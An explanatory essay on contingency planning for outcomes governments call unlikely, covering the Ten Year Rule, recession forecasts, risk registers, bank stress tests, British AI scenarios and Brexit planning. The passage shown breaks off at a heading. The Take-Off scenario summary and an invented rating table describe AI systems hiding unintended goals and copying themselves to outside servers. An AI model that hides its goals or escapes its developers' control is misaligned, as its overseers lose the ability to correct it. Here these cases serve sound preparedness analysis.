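# Contingency planning by governments and AI companies for outcomes they consider unlikely

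## What it means to plan for an outcome you have called unlikely

Contingency planning means preparing a response to an event before anyone knows whether it will happen. Governments, armed forces, central banks and companies all do it. Much of it deals with events that everyone expects sooner or later, such as floods and power cuts. A more awkward part deals with outcomes that the institution itself has called unlikely or left out of its forecasts, such as a great war in a period of settled peace, the fall of a currency that the central bank is defending, or a pandemic unlike the last one. These outcomes now include progress in artificial intelligence (AI) much faster than governments expect.

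Planning of this kind is awkward in practice because someone has to ask for money and senior attention for an event that the institution has publicly called unlikely.

### How a forecast becomes an assumption

An official forecast is the outcome that an institution publicly expects and bases its ordinary policy on. Budgets need a forecast because a ministry cannot plan next year's staffing for five futures at once. It picks the likeliest, and officials further down write their own plans as though that outcome were certain. The forecast then becomes a planning assumption, a statement that planners treat as true so that they can write a plan, whether or not it is likely. *Managing Assumptions in Planning and Execution* (Marshall, 2011) explains that American military doctrine distinguishes assumptions, which are suppositions, from facts, which planners know to be true. *Assumption-Based Planning*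 (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes a method that the research institute RAND developed for the US Army, in which an assumption is important if finding it false would force significant changes in what the organisation does or plans to do.

In August 1919, for example, the British Cabinet told the armed services to draw up their spending estimates on the assumption that the British Empire would fight no great war for ten years and would need no expeditionary force for one. This instruction, which became known as the Ten Year Rule, originally allowed for emergencies. Prime Minister Ramsay MacDonald later recalled in the House of Commons that the services were also to provide for expanding their trained units in an emergency (Hansard, 1924). In 1928 the Cabinet removed the end date. *The Basis of Service Estimates*, a Cabinet minute of that year, contains the new wording, that "at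 any given date there will be no major war for ten years", which meant that the ten-year period restarted every day. Arthur Balfour, a former prime minister, objected that nobody could rule out war from any given moment, but he did not prevail.

Britain's yearly spending on the armed forces fell from £766 million in 1919–20 to £102 million in 1932. The Ten Year Rule does not explain the whole fall. The largest part came in the first two years, as the wartime forces went home, and historians now think the rule had little effect on the services' policies before 1924. From about 1925, however, the Treasury could use it to refuse almost any request. By April 1931 the head of the navy was reporting that no port in the Empire had adequate defences. The Cabinet dropped the rule in March 1932, after Japanese attacks on Manchuria and Shanghai, but added that this did not justify higher spending during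 a depression. It did not decide to make good the deficiencies until the autumn of 1934, and then over five years. Replacing what the services had gone without took most of a decade. Defence spending rose from £113.9 million in 1934–35 to £382.5 million in 1938–39, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *The fourth arm of defence*.

An excluded outcome can lose its resources without anyone deciding to cut them, because budgets follow the estimates and staffing depends on budgets. Ambitious officials avoid jobs dealing with something ministers say they do not expect, and once those jobs are empty no one is left to raise the subject. After a few years, people in the institution may not remember that it chose to exclude the outcome. RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), a later book on the same method, traces many unwelcome surprises to assumptions that leaders had "forgotten" they were making.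 Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, find a related failure in American foreign policy. Before the attacks of September 11, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, policymakers could see many of the forces at work but for the most part did not plan for the hardest form those forces might take.

Dewar and colleagues accept that planning on one likely future was reasonable during the Cold War, when the world changed slowly. They object to it in uncertain times, when the likeliest future may not be very likely. If a ministry can imagine six futures and gives the likeliest a 30 per cent chance, a plan that fits only that future has a 70 per cent chance of being the wrong plan.

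### Three meanings of "officially unlikely"

Officials and journalists use the word "unlikely" for three quite different situations.

Calling an outcome unlikely can mean that somebody has given it a low probability. A risk office, for example, may put the chance of a certain disaster at one in 100 each year. The number may be wrong, but colleagues can dispute it, consider it alongside the damage the disaster would do, and calculate the risk over a longer period. If the yearly chance stays the same, the disaster has a nearly 10 per cent chance of happening at least once in ten years.

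Sometimes an institution leaves an outcome out of its forecast and gives it no probability. Under the Ten Year Rule, the Cabinet told the armed services what to assume about war without stating how probable war was. Outsiders tend to mistake this omission for a very low estimate. Officials may have left the outcome out because it falls between two departments, or because it never occurred to them. They may also face deep uncertainty, in which experts cannot agree on the probabilities or even on the list of possible outcomes.

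The remaining situation is public denial. A finance minister defending a fixed exchange rate has to deny that the government will devalue, right up to the day it does, because any sign of doubt gives holders of the currency a reason to sell. In private, the minister may think devaluation quite probable. Officials in the ministry have no trouble believing it could happen, but a leaked plan for it could help bring it about.

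A planner who confuses these situations will choose the wrong remedy. If the outcome has been given a low probability, planners should debate how much preparation that probability justifies. If the forecast omits the outcome, someone first has to add it to the list of outcomes to consider. If the government or company has denied the outcome, it has to decide who may know that a plan exists.

### The plan and its two tests

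A contingency plan is a plan that an institution will carry out only if a stated event happens. It is a dormant plan from the time the people responsible approve it until they put it into effect. Armed forces usually attach such plans to their main ones. *Joint Planning*, the US armed forces' manual on the subject, treats contingency plans as branches and sequels of campaign plans, meaning alternatives to them or plans for what comes next. This saves work, but planners can carry an unnoticed assumption from the main plan into the contingency plan.

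To write the plan, officials set the official forecast aside and treat the unlikely event as if it had occurred. Dewar and colleagues, who mean this as a device for thinking, observe that it "ascribes certainty to a failure that is only plausible". A minister can approve a plan for a great war without predicting one or changing the forecast. People often miss this once a plan becomes public.

A signpost is something officials watch because a change in it would show that a planning assumption is failing. A trigger is the observation or decision that puts a dormant plan, or one stage of it, into effect. German rearmament was a signpost for interwar Britain because it gave officials reason to re-examine their assumption of peace. An order to mobilise would have been a trigger. An institution can watch many signposts, even slightly unreliable ones, because a false alarm leads only to some extra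 meetings, while a false trigger can shut down an industry or alarm investors.

Two tests help in judging a plan that may never be used. A plan is credible if the people who must act on it, or whom it is meant to reassure, believe the institution would carry it out. It is usable if the staff, legal powers, money, supplies and information it requires are in place when the institution needs them. A plan can pass either test and fail the other. For example, a ministry might have a trained team and a full warehouse, while every company it deals with is sure that no minister would give the order. Or everyone might believe the minister would act, even though the legal power to do so has expired.

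### Why fast AI progress belongs here

The best-known measure of AI's pace comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. METR then runs AI systems on the same tasks and fits a curve relating each system's chance of success to the human time. A system's time horizon is the task length, in skilled-human time, at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success. This measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the system works unattended. AI is usually several times faster than people on the tasks it gets right.

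In March 2025 the leading AI model had a time horizon of about one hour. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), put public models at up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon grows tenfold in a year. If the trend held, 27 hours would become about 270 by November 2027, or nearly seven working weeks, and a government that revised its AI plans every two years would find the horizon a hundred times longer at each revision.

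Researchers dispute whether such numbers apply to ordinary work. METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, unlike most jobs. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, a job that calls for judgement, its staff found none of the results useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's measure with data from inside AI companies. For tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times those that OpenAI recorded in its own work and 41 times those that Google recorded. This is a serious objection to using METR's curve to predict dates, but a weaker objection to having a plan, because a government that cannot tell which figures to trust cannot rule out fast AI progress.

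The event that worries planners is a feedback loop described in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). As AI systems take over more of the research that improves AI, they add up to a larger and faster research workforce, which builds better systems, which enlarge the workforce again. The paper calls this an "intelligence explosion" if it compresses years of progress into months or less. Whether the loop speeds up depends on the returns to research effort, *r*. If *r* is below 1, new ideas become harder to find faster than the workforce grows, and progress slows. At exactly 1 the pace holds steady, and above 1 it accelerates. The paper cites estimates from 1.2 to 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range after full automation, and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half, and a year's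 worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

Chan and colleagues themselves list other things that may well get in the way: shortages of computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and training runs that take months. There is some evidence from practice, but little of it is open to inspection. In October 2026 METR examined research at Anthropic, a leading AI company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own work probably accounted for most of the increase. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so readers have to take much of the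 reasoning on trust. Planners would do well to distinguish the full automation of AI research from the explosion that might follow, as Davidson does in *Updates from METR report* (2026). He now expects full automation sooner than he did, but still calls the explosion "far from inevitable".

Most governments have not called very fast AI progress unlikely. They leave it out of their central case and give it no probability. The British government has published scenarios for AI, but these are not forecasts. Many people in AI companies expect very fast progress. Chan's co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, and even they say only that an explosion is possible and that the evidence is preliminary. "Officially unlikely" therefore means here that government forecasts omit the outcome, and it would be wrong to report it as a consensus among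 experts.

Chan and colleagues argue that an explosion would happen too fast for normal policymaking, so governments would have to prepare plans in advance and activate them as evidence came in.

### An invented fast-AI plan

A hypothetical government officially forecasts that AI will improve steadily for ten years while firms and workers adjust. The forecast includes no figure for faster progress, but officials keep a dormant plan in case automated AI research compresses years of progress into months. The plan has twelve elements that the government must have ready, such as a team that can assess a new AI system at short notice or a legal order already in draft. Together they cost £20 million a year, an average of about £1.7 million each. If the plan goes unused for ten years, it will have cost £200 million, and a sceptical finance ministry will ask every year what the money has bought.

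The officials in charge of this invented plan first choose which outcomes deserve a plan, since no government can prepare for everything. They get approval to plan and decide what to keep secret. Then they decide how much to prepare, which is how they arrive at the £20 million, and write a plan that staff can carry out immediately but still change on the day. They set the trigger before anyone is under pressure. They rehearse the plan and fix any faults this reveals. Their last and longest job is to keep the plan usable through years in which nothing happens, while the people who wrote it move to other posts and the telephone numbers in it stop working. The steps don't always happen in this order. If a rehearsal reveals a missing legal power, for example, the officials have to go back to ministers for approval they thought they already had.

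## Choosing which unlikely outcomes to plan for

The easiest way to shorten a list of outcomes to plan for is to drop those forecasters do not expect, but whether that is safe depends on how often such outcomes happen anyway.

### The forecasting record

Recessions offer the best evidence of how well forecasters foresee unlikely outcomes, because economists publish growth forecasts every month and learn within two years whether they were right. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) compared forecasts with results for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014 and found 153 recessions, defined as years in which a country's output fell. In April of the year before, the average private forecast showed output falling in only 5 of them. The count rose to 14 by that October, 84 by the following April, and 118 by October of the recession year itself. The International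 Monetary Fund's forecasts showed 6 of the 153 in April of the year before.

Economists seldom made the opposite mistake of predicting a recession that never came. They did so 8 times in the same early forecasts, and 5 of their 13 recession predictions were right. A finance minister should take a prediction with that record seriously. Forecasts of growth were much less informative. Recessions occurred in 148 of the 1,293 cases in which economists expected growth, or 11.4 per cent, compared with 11.7 per cent of all cases. A ministry that skipped its recession planning because economists forecast growth would have been relying on almost no information.

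These forecasts were single figures, not probabilities. An economist who forecasts 2 per cent growth may privately put the chance of a recession at one in five, but a budget official sees only the 2 per cent. An and colleagues found that forecasters cut their figures as a recession approached, though far too little. The forecasters' figures were also too low in booms, which suggests that they stay too close to the normal growth rate in both cases.

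Some forecasts of AI progress are given as probabilities. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran a tournament for 169 subject experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier contests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checks the 38 questions that now have answers. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a probability of 2.3 per cent and experts 8.6 per cent. Across the olympiad question and three other tests of AI, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent.

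An event that good forecasters put at 2.3 per cent should still happen about one time in 43, so the olympiad result alone proves little. Four misses in the same direction are stronger evidence, although all four tests measured the same general advance. The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology, so planners can't fix the problem by assuming that all technology arrives early. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

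People who follow AI closely do better over a single year. The research group Epoch AI, in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, looked at predictions by 421 people, most of whom already expected rapid progress. Their median forecast for the best AI system's score on a very hard mathematics test was 40 per cent, and the actual score was 40.7. Their forecast for a cybersecurity test was too low, at 62 per cent against an actual 82. They were further off on revenue, expecting three leading AI companies to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, just over half the $30.4 billion the companies reached.

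Forecasts of AI capabilities made in 2026 have quickly become outdated. In January the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest time horizon on METR's tests would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecasts much too conservative. But METR's November figure of 27 hours, on harder tasks, is close to her January guess. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives experts' median forecast for a stricter version of the measure, which requires success 80 per cent of the time, as 3.4 hours at the end of 2026. METR had already measured 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, three days before the survey closed.

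In 2025 the same panel estimated the chance that AI would help solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven questions in mathematics, by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* gives the median as 20.4 per cent among experts and 20.5 per cent among superforecasters. OpenAI released a solution to one of the problems in September 2026. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved another, the Riemann hypothesis. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes how independent mathematicians then verified the proof by computer. The panel's question is still unresolved, because it counts only solutions that the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts, at least two years after publication. Some forecasters may have given low numbers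 because of that rule and not because they doubted AI, and an official who read only the medians could not have known which reason applied.

Planners can learn a good deal about the next year from forecasts like these, but the forecasts are a poor reason to exclude an outcome from contingency planning.

### Ranking by likelihood and impact

Governments most often use a risk register to choose which unlikely outcomes to plan for. Officials list what could go wrong, estimate how likely each event is and how much harm it would do, and give most attention to those that score high on both. The British government keeps a classified National Security Risk Assessment and publishes a shorter National Risk Register drawn from it. For each risk, officials describe a reasonable worst case, the worst version they judge plausible enough to prepare for.

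Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, write that the British assessment excludes emerging risks more than two years away and any risk with a likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year. Accounts of the time limit differ, probably because the government changed it. For the 2023 edition of the public register, officials looked two years ahead for deliberate attacks and five years ahead for accidents and natural hazards.

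The likelihood floor is so low that it can hardly explain why registers leave out AI disasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. Spread evenly over the years, that is about 4 per cent a year, almost 4,000 times the floor, or nearly 8 per cent over two years. AI disasters are hard to include because a register needs particular events, each with its own likelihood, and "something AI-driven" is too general. Once officials divide the 62 per cent among dozens of particular events, each looks improbable, and nobody can defend its estimated likelihood. The British register avoids this difficulty by treating AI as a chronic risk, which builds up over time, rather than as a sudden emergency.

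Ranking is also unreliable when experts disagree widely about how likely an outcome is. Suppose the invented government puts the yearly chance of a coastal flood at 2 per cent and the damage at £5 billion, an average loss of £100 million a year. Its advisers think that a sudden leap in AI would cost £50 billion, but their estimates of the yearly chance run from 0.1 to 10 per cent, so the average loss is between £50 million and £5 billion a year. That is half the flood's average loss on the lowest estimate and fifty times it on the highest, so the order of the two risks in the register depends on which adviser the officials believe.

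Britain's pandemic planning went wrong for a different reason. Officials took the danger seriously, but they planned for influenza, which topped the register from 2008 to 2020, as Mengesha and colleagues point out. The 2017 public register estimated that an influenza pandemic could kill up to 750,000 people and a new infectious disease up to 100. Exercise Cygnus, the government's large pandemic rehearsal of 2016, also used influenza. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in its Module 1 report (2024) that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Officials had assumed that a pandemic virus would spread whatever they did, so they had planned more for coping with the sick and the dead than for stopping transmission. The plans also had not allowed for a virus that people without symptoms could spread, as they did with Covid-19.

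In this case the high ranking may have made matters worse, because ministers could point out that the risk was top-rated and already had a plan. The Inquiry recommended that officials assess a range of scenarios instead of relying on a single reasonable worst case. A register works well for floods and power cuts, which have long records and are similar from one event to the next. For a new kind of danger, officials are guessing at the likelihood, and their single worst case may not cover what happens.

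### Severe scenarios and reverse stress tests

Bank regulators have less need to rank dangers, because they can test whether a bank would survive any given danger. In a stress test, a bank calculates its losses in a scenario that the regulator considers severe but plausible. The regulator then decides whether the bank has enough capital, meaning its owners' money, to absorb those losses.

The best-known example is the stress test that American regulators ran on the country's 19 largest banking groups in early 2009, during the financial crisis. They used a baseline scenario that followed the average of private economic forecasts at the time, and an adverse scenario in which the economy did worse.

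| US unemployment, yearly average | 2009 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline path | 8.4% | 8.8% |
| Adverse path | 8.9% | 10.3% |
| What happened | 9.3% | 9.6% |

Unemployment in 2009, the first year of the scenario, was higher than the regulators had assumed even in their adverse case. They had used the consensus forecast as the baseline for that case, so the forecast's error carried over into the test. The adverse path for 2009 was only half a percentage point above the baseline, and the baseline turned out to be nearly a full point too low. An and colleagues found that consensus forecasts are least accurate as a recession approaches, which suggests that this will happen often.

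The test was still useful. The second year of the adverse path was harsher than the real one, and the regulators told ten of the banking groups to raise a total of about $75 billion. A bank with enough capital for 10.3 per cent unemployment can survive 9.6 per cent, whichever year it comes. The scenario had to be hard enough to expose weak banks, but it did not have to be a good prediction. The method fails when none of the planners will call the true danger plausible. In 2005, for example, many bankers would have found a fall in house prices across the whole United States far-fetched.

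Reverse stress tests let a firm examine an outcome without first arguing over whether it is plausible. Britain's financial regulator began requiring them after the 2008 crisis. The firm assumes that its business has failed, then works backwards to find events that could have caused the failure. After that, it considers how likely those events are and whether to protect itself against them.

The invented fast-AI plan shows how this works outside banking. Suppose its assessment team needs eight weeks to test a new AI system. Officials define failure as ministers deciding based on findings that no longer describe the AI systems in use, and they judge that findings go out of date after six months of progress at today's pace. Six months is 26 weeks, so the plan fails if progress runs at more than about three and a quarter times today's pace. At ten times today's pace, the speed-up that Chan and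 colleagues consider possible, AI would make a year and a half of progress during the eight weeks of testing. The officials have found a weakness without estimating any probabilities. They can shorten the test or arrange for the team to start before a company releases its system.

A reverse stress test is limited to the failures that planners are willing to imagine. It produces a list of these failures but doesn't show which to deal with first. A department that assesses its own plan has an incentive to choose a failure that would be hard to cause.

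### Scenarios without probabilities

Some planners describe several different futures in detail without assigning them probabilities. The main British example for AI is *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026 by the Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on science. The Office left estimates of likelihood outside the report's scope. It wants departments to test their policies against each future to find where those policies would fail.

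The Office begins with six "critical uncertainties", matters that are important and hard to predict: how capable AI becomes, how widely companies and countries share in it, how secure and controllable it is, how far people adopt it, how many workers it displaces, and how well countries cooperate. It scores each from 1 to 5, and its five scenarios combine the scores differently. AI progress slows in Slow Burn and Open Frontier. It continues in Augmented Growth, where most workers keep their jobs, and in Transformation Economy, where workers lose them in large numbers. In Take-Off, it accelerates sharply.

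| Uncertainty | Slow Burn | Transformation Economy | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Distribution and access | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Security | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Adoption | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Labour displacement | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Global cooperation | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Take-Off is the closest thing the British government has published to an account of very fast AI progress. In it, the leading systems outperform experts at almost all mental work from 2029, after automated AI research sets off rapid self-improvement. A partnership between the US government and American companies controls the best systems. Close allies, including Britain, get limited access several months later, and the public waits several months more. China is close behind, and both sides neglect safety to keep up. During training, the leading system has picked up goals that its developers did not intend, and it hides them.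 It already controls critical systems by the time a leaked memo suggests that it tried to copy itself to an outside server. The economy grows as fast as in the years after the Second World War, yet unemployment is higher than in a recession.

The Office assumes that the British government does nothing in any of the scenarios, so that a department can add its own policy and see what changes. Take-Off is therefore not a forecast that Britain would be helpless.

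The Office arrived at five scenarios by a method it first used in 2023, when it had five uncertainties. Each had two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. Analysts compared every outcome with every other and removed the combinations that did not make sense together, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they found most varied and informative. For the 2026 edition, the Office separated job losses from adoption, which gave it a sixth uncertainty, and rewrote all the scenarios. Six uncertainties with five possible scores each allow 15,625 combinations, so any five scenarios are a very small sample.

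Both cuts could remove futures that matter. Experts may find a combination incoherent one year and ordinary three years later, and a vote favours futures that many people already find interesting. Users then narrow the set further. When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios, it assumed high AI capability and used only three of them, leaving out both futures in which progress slows. That is a reasonable way to stress-test a health system, but it assumes an outcome that the full set of scenarios treated as uncertain.

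The dates in a scenario can also mislead. In Transformation Economy, AI systems complete tasks that would take an experienced person a month or longer, from 2029 onwards. If METR's November trend continued, they would complete software tasks of that length by late 2027, but only half the time, whereas errors are rare in the scenario. The Office warns against extrapolating from that one measure. Still, a department that took "2029" literally might think it had about a year longer to prepare than it does. The slow scenarios are becoming outdated too. In Slow Burn, AI is still poor at producing new insights in 2030, which is harder to believe since the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, although AI in that scenario can beat experts wherever a computer can check the answer.

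The larger problem is that nobody has to act on a scenario after reading it. A minister can read all five with interest and still plan around the official forecast.

### Planning by capability

Capability-based planning is an attempt to turn scenarios into a list of jobs. American defence planners adopted it to avoid building their forces around one particular enemy. Planners ask what a government would need to be able to do in many different futures, and they give priority to the capabilities that recur across them. Here "capability" means something the government can do in response, not an ability of an AI system.

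Robust decision making is a method that Lempert, Popper and Bankes developed at RAND. Analysts test a proposed plan against many possible futures, usually on a computer. They look for what the failures have in common, change the plan and test it again. This is closer to a search for every way the plan could fail than a reverse stress test, which finds only one. The goal is a plan that does tolerably well in most futures, even if another plan would do better in the likeliest one.

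Mengesha and colleagues have applied the approach to four kinds of AI crisis: loss of control, in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control and control is very costly or impossible to regain; the concentration of power in a few hands; biological attacks that use AI; and cyberattacks that use AI. For each kind, they choose three yes-or-no features, which give eight combinations. For loss of control, the features are whether a few actors or many have the AI capability, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has already begun to improve itself. They then look for a scenario that fits each combination and, if several fit, choose the most severe.

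This procedure is meant to stop a fashionable threat from dominating the list. The American government once derived its list of required capabilities from 15 national planning scenarios, 12 of which concerned terrorism, so the capabilities leaned heavily towards terrorism. The government also kept using those scenarios long after the threats had changed.

Next the team lists capabilities, each made up of an action and something to act on. For example, "contain" paired with "deployment" means stopping the use of an AI system that is already in service. For every pairing of a capability with a scenario, raters answer three yes-or-no questions, which the paper calls gates. They ask whether the scenario creates a need for the capability, whether a competent government could improvise it in time without special preparation, and whether the response would fail without it. The raters then score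 from 1 to 3 how much the capability would help and how much harm using it would do to others. Scoring help and harm separately matters because shutting down a system may work perfectly and still cut off a hospital.

The government in this example can rate its draft legal order, which would require a company to withdraw an AI system from use. The government, scenarios and ratings below are all invented.

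| Invented scenario | Severity | Needed? | Can improvise? | Necessary? | Help | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A system has copied itself to rented servers | 3 | Yes | No | No | 1 | 2 |
| A system with hidden goals is in wide public use | 3 | Yes | No | Yes | 3 | 2 |
| Criminals use a public system to attack hospitals | 1 | Yes | Yes | No | 2 | 2 |
| A specialist biology system helps to make a pathogen | 2 | Yes | No | Yes | 3 | 1 |
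| Criminals use a model that anyone can download | 1 | No | – | – | – | – |
| A system that runs power stations malfunctions | 2 | Yes | No | Yes | 3 | 3 |

How good the order looks depends on the government's priorities, which Mengesha and colleagues express as five possible rules. Under the "no-regret" rule, a capability counts wherever it helps at least moderately (a score of 2 or more) without severe harm (2 or less). The order passes in three of the six scenarios: hidden goals, hospitals and the pathogen. If only decisive help counts (3, again without severe harm), it passes in two. If the government will accept expense to itself but no harm to outsiders (harm of 1), it passes only for the pathogen. A government worried about gaps in its response would count the three scenarios where the order both helps and is necessary, which include the power stations. If it cares only about the worst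 cases (severity of 3), one scenario remains.

The order can be improvised in one of the five scenarios that call for it, but in the other four it will come too late unless someone has drafted it beforehand. That is a strong argument for having it ready, and the officials have made that argument without agreeing on how likely any of the scenarios is.

The result in this row also changes easily. If the team added two more scenarios about downloadable models, which no company can withdraw, the no-regret share would drop from 50 to 38 per cent, even though the order itself had not changed. If the team lowered the harm in the last row from 3 to 2 because hospitals have generators, the share in the original six scenarios would rise to 67 per cent. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge the first problem. They give every scenario equal weight to avoid prediction, but an outcome then counts for more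 if more of the chosen scenarios involve it.

In their own pilot, two capabilities came near the top under every rule except the one that counts only decisive help: getting the government's institutions moving, and acting jointly with other countries. Under that rule, getting institutions moving passed in 4 per cent of scenarios, while stopping the use of a deployed system ranked first with 32 per cent. If the general pattern holds, a government could start on coordination before ministers settle how much risk to accept. A partial response may be worth very little, however, because some loss-of-control scenarios in the pilot required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no substitute for any of them.

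The team had time to rate only those 13 of the 65 capabilities on its list. No capability received more than two ratings, and the raters were the researchers themselves rather than officials who had run emergencies. A complete exercise would cover 65 capabilities in 28 scenarios, or 1,820 pairings, each needing five judgements. The researchers say they consider the rankings tentative, and a government should not base a budget on them. The pilot is more persuasive as evidence that a small team can do the work.

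Their claim that the results suit any future the British government has in mind deserves some caution. They found that each of their scenarios could occur in at least two of the Government Office for Science's five futures, but only 14 per cent of the scenarios fitted Slow Burn. A minister who expects AI progress to slow could therefore accept the method and still see little need for the capabilities.

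Capability-based planning fails when the capabilities are so general that nobody can object to them. "Coordination", for example, will rate highly in any matrix, and a department can claim to have it already. The ratings for things no government has done, such as shutting down an AI system that resists, are informed guesses. The method also doesn't specify how much of each capability to buy or when to use it, as Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge.

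### Using the methods together

The invented government can combine methods. It can keep its register for floods, where likelihood estimates are meaningful, and put any serious risk without an agreed likelihood on a separate list instead of dropping it. Fast AI progress goes on that list. Officials use the events of Take-Off but ignore the date, and add a few scenarios in which the fast progress happens inside one secretive company or in a country that shares no information. They then work out what the government would need to be able to do in these scenarios, which gives them most of the plan's twelve elements.

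Then they run the reverse stress test on the result and find that an eight-week assessment is too slow. The team needs access to AI systems before release, and companies may not give it without a law or an agreement, so the team now has to ask ministers for one.

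## Getting approval to plan, and deciding what to keep secret

When officials ask ministers for a law, money or an agreement with companies, more people learn that a plan exists. Ministers may decide they would rather not have the plan, or that hardly anyone should know about it.

### Why leaders forbid planning or hide it

People may take a contingency plan as a sign of doubt. If a government is campaigning for one result and newspapers find out that its officials are preparing for the other, its opponents will use the preparations against it. A leak can also help cause the event itself, as when a finance ministry's plan for devaluation becomes public.

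Leaders also worry about moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when somebody else will bear the loss. A bank that has read the central bank's rescue plan has less reason to keep its own cash. Some central bankers therefore prefer to stay vague. Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, took the opposite view in September 2008, just after officials had let the investment bank Lehman Brothers fail. American Banker quotes him telling colleagues that the government should give "clear indication in what circumstances and on what terms the government will intervene" before a crisis begins. If the published terms are harsh enough, banks have a reason to avoid needing the rescue.

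### The British referendum

David Cameron's government campaigned to keep Britain in the European Union (EU) in the referendum of June 2016. It told departments not to plan for a vote to leave, apart from limited work by the Treasury and the Bank of England on the immediate financial shock. Philip Hammond, the foreign secretary, told MPs after the vote that this had been deliberate. *Lack of Whitehall Brexit planning "not an oversight"* (Foster, 2016) reports him saying that planning could have prompted claims of "scaremongering" and amounted to an unwarranted intervention in the campaign. His concern was reasonable, because ministers were already warning of the dangers of leaving, and a leaked list of emergency measures would have looked like another such warning. But the risk was that the plans would be discovered, which was a reason to keep them secret rather than to have none.

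After the country voted to leave, Lord West, a former head of the navy, told a magazine that defence officials were "running around like headless chickens" (quoted in Civil Service World). The House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee judged in *Equipping the Government for Brexit* (July 2016) that the decision not to let the main departments plan "amounted to gross negligence" and had worsened the uncertainty after the vote. A separate committee of MPs and peers complained that the government had omitted the consequences of leaving from its 2015 defence and security review. Its members thought ministers had put political interests above national security (Foster, 2016, *Lack of post-Brexit defence planning put politics over security, says committee*).

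These politicians all made their judgements after they knew the result, and it is hard to say how much a plan would have helped. The experience did not quickly change the government's habits. In March 2017 the Foreign Affairs Committee found no evidence that the new government was seriously planning for Britain to leave the EU without an agreement. It warned that repeating the mistake would be "a serious dereliction of duty" (quoted in Regulation Tomorrow, 2017).

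The Bank of England began studying a British exit from the EU more than a year before the referendum. It called the work Project Bookend and gave it to a few senior economists under Sir Jon Cunliffe, who oversaw financial stability. Most of the Bank's staff were not supposed to know. On 22 May 2015 the Bank's head of press accidentally emailed details to an editor at *The Guardian*, including a cover story for anyone who asked about the project. The Daily Star's *Email error reveals UK bank's EU project* quotes the cover story, which was that the team was studying "a broad range of European economic issues", with no mention of the referendum.

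The opposition Labour Party criticised the Bank's "secrecy and concealment", according to Channel 4 News' *Email blunder reveals secret Bank Brexit study* (2015). The Bank of England (2015) confirmed the study the same day and promised to disclose it later. It said the work should surprise nobody, since the referendum was government policy and the Bank was responsible for assessing the risks. The cover story was harder to defend than the study, which the Bank could justify in a couple of sentences. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bank of England Disables Auto-Complete After Email Blunder* reported that the Bank also switched off autocomplete in its email.

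The Bank made its practical preparations public. Its offers to lend could reassure banks only if they knew about them. In March 2016 it said it would hold three extra auctions at which banks could borrow from it, two in the days before the vote and one just after. On the morning of the result its governor, Mark Carney, said it could provide more than £250 billion through its normal lending.

The Bank could do all this under its existing responsibilities, while departments waited for an instruction that never came. Bernard Jenkin, who chaired the Commons committee that oversees the civil service, argued that officials should be free to make whatever preparations they think necessary without ministers' instructions (Dunton 2016, *Brexit*). Complete freedom would be hard to justify because officials answer to elected ministers. A standing rule that departments plan for both results of any referendum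 would be easier to defend. Ministers could approve it when no referendum was pending, and afterwards nobody could infer from a plan which result they expected.

### The Greek exit plan

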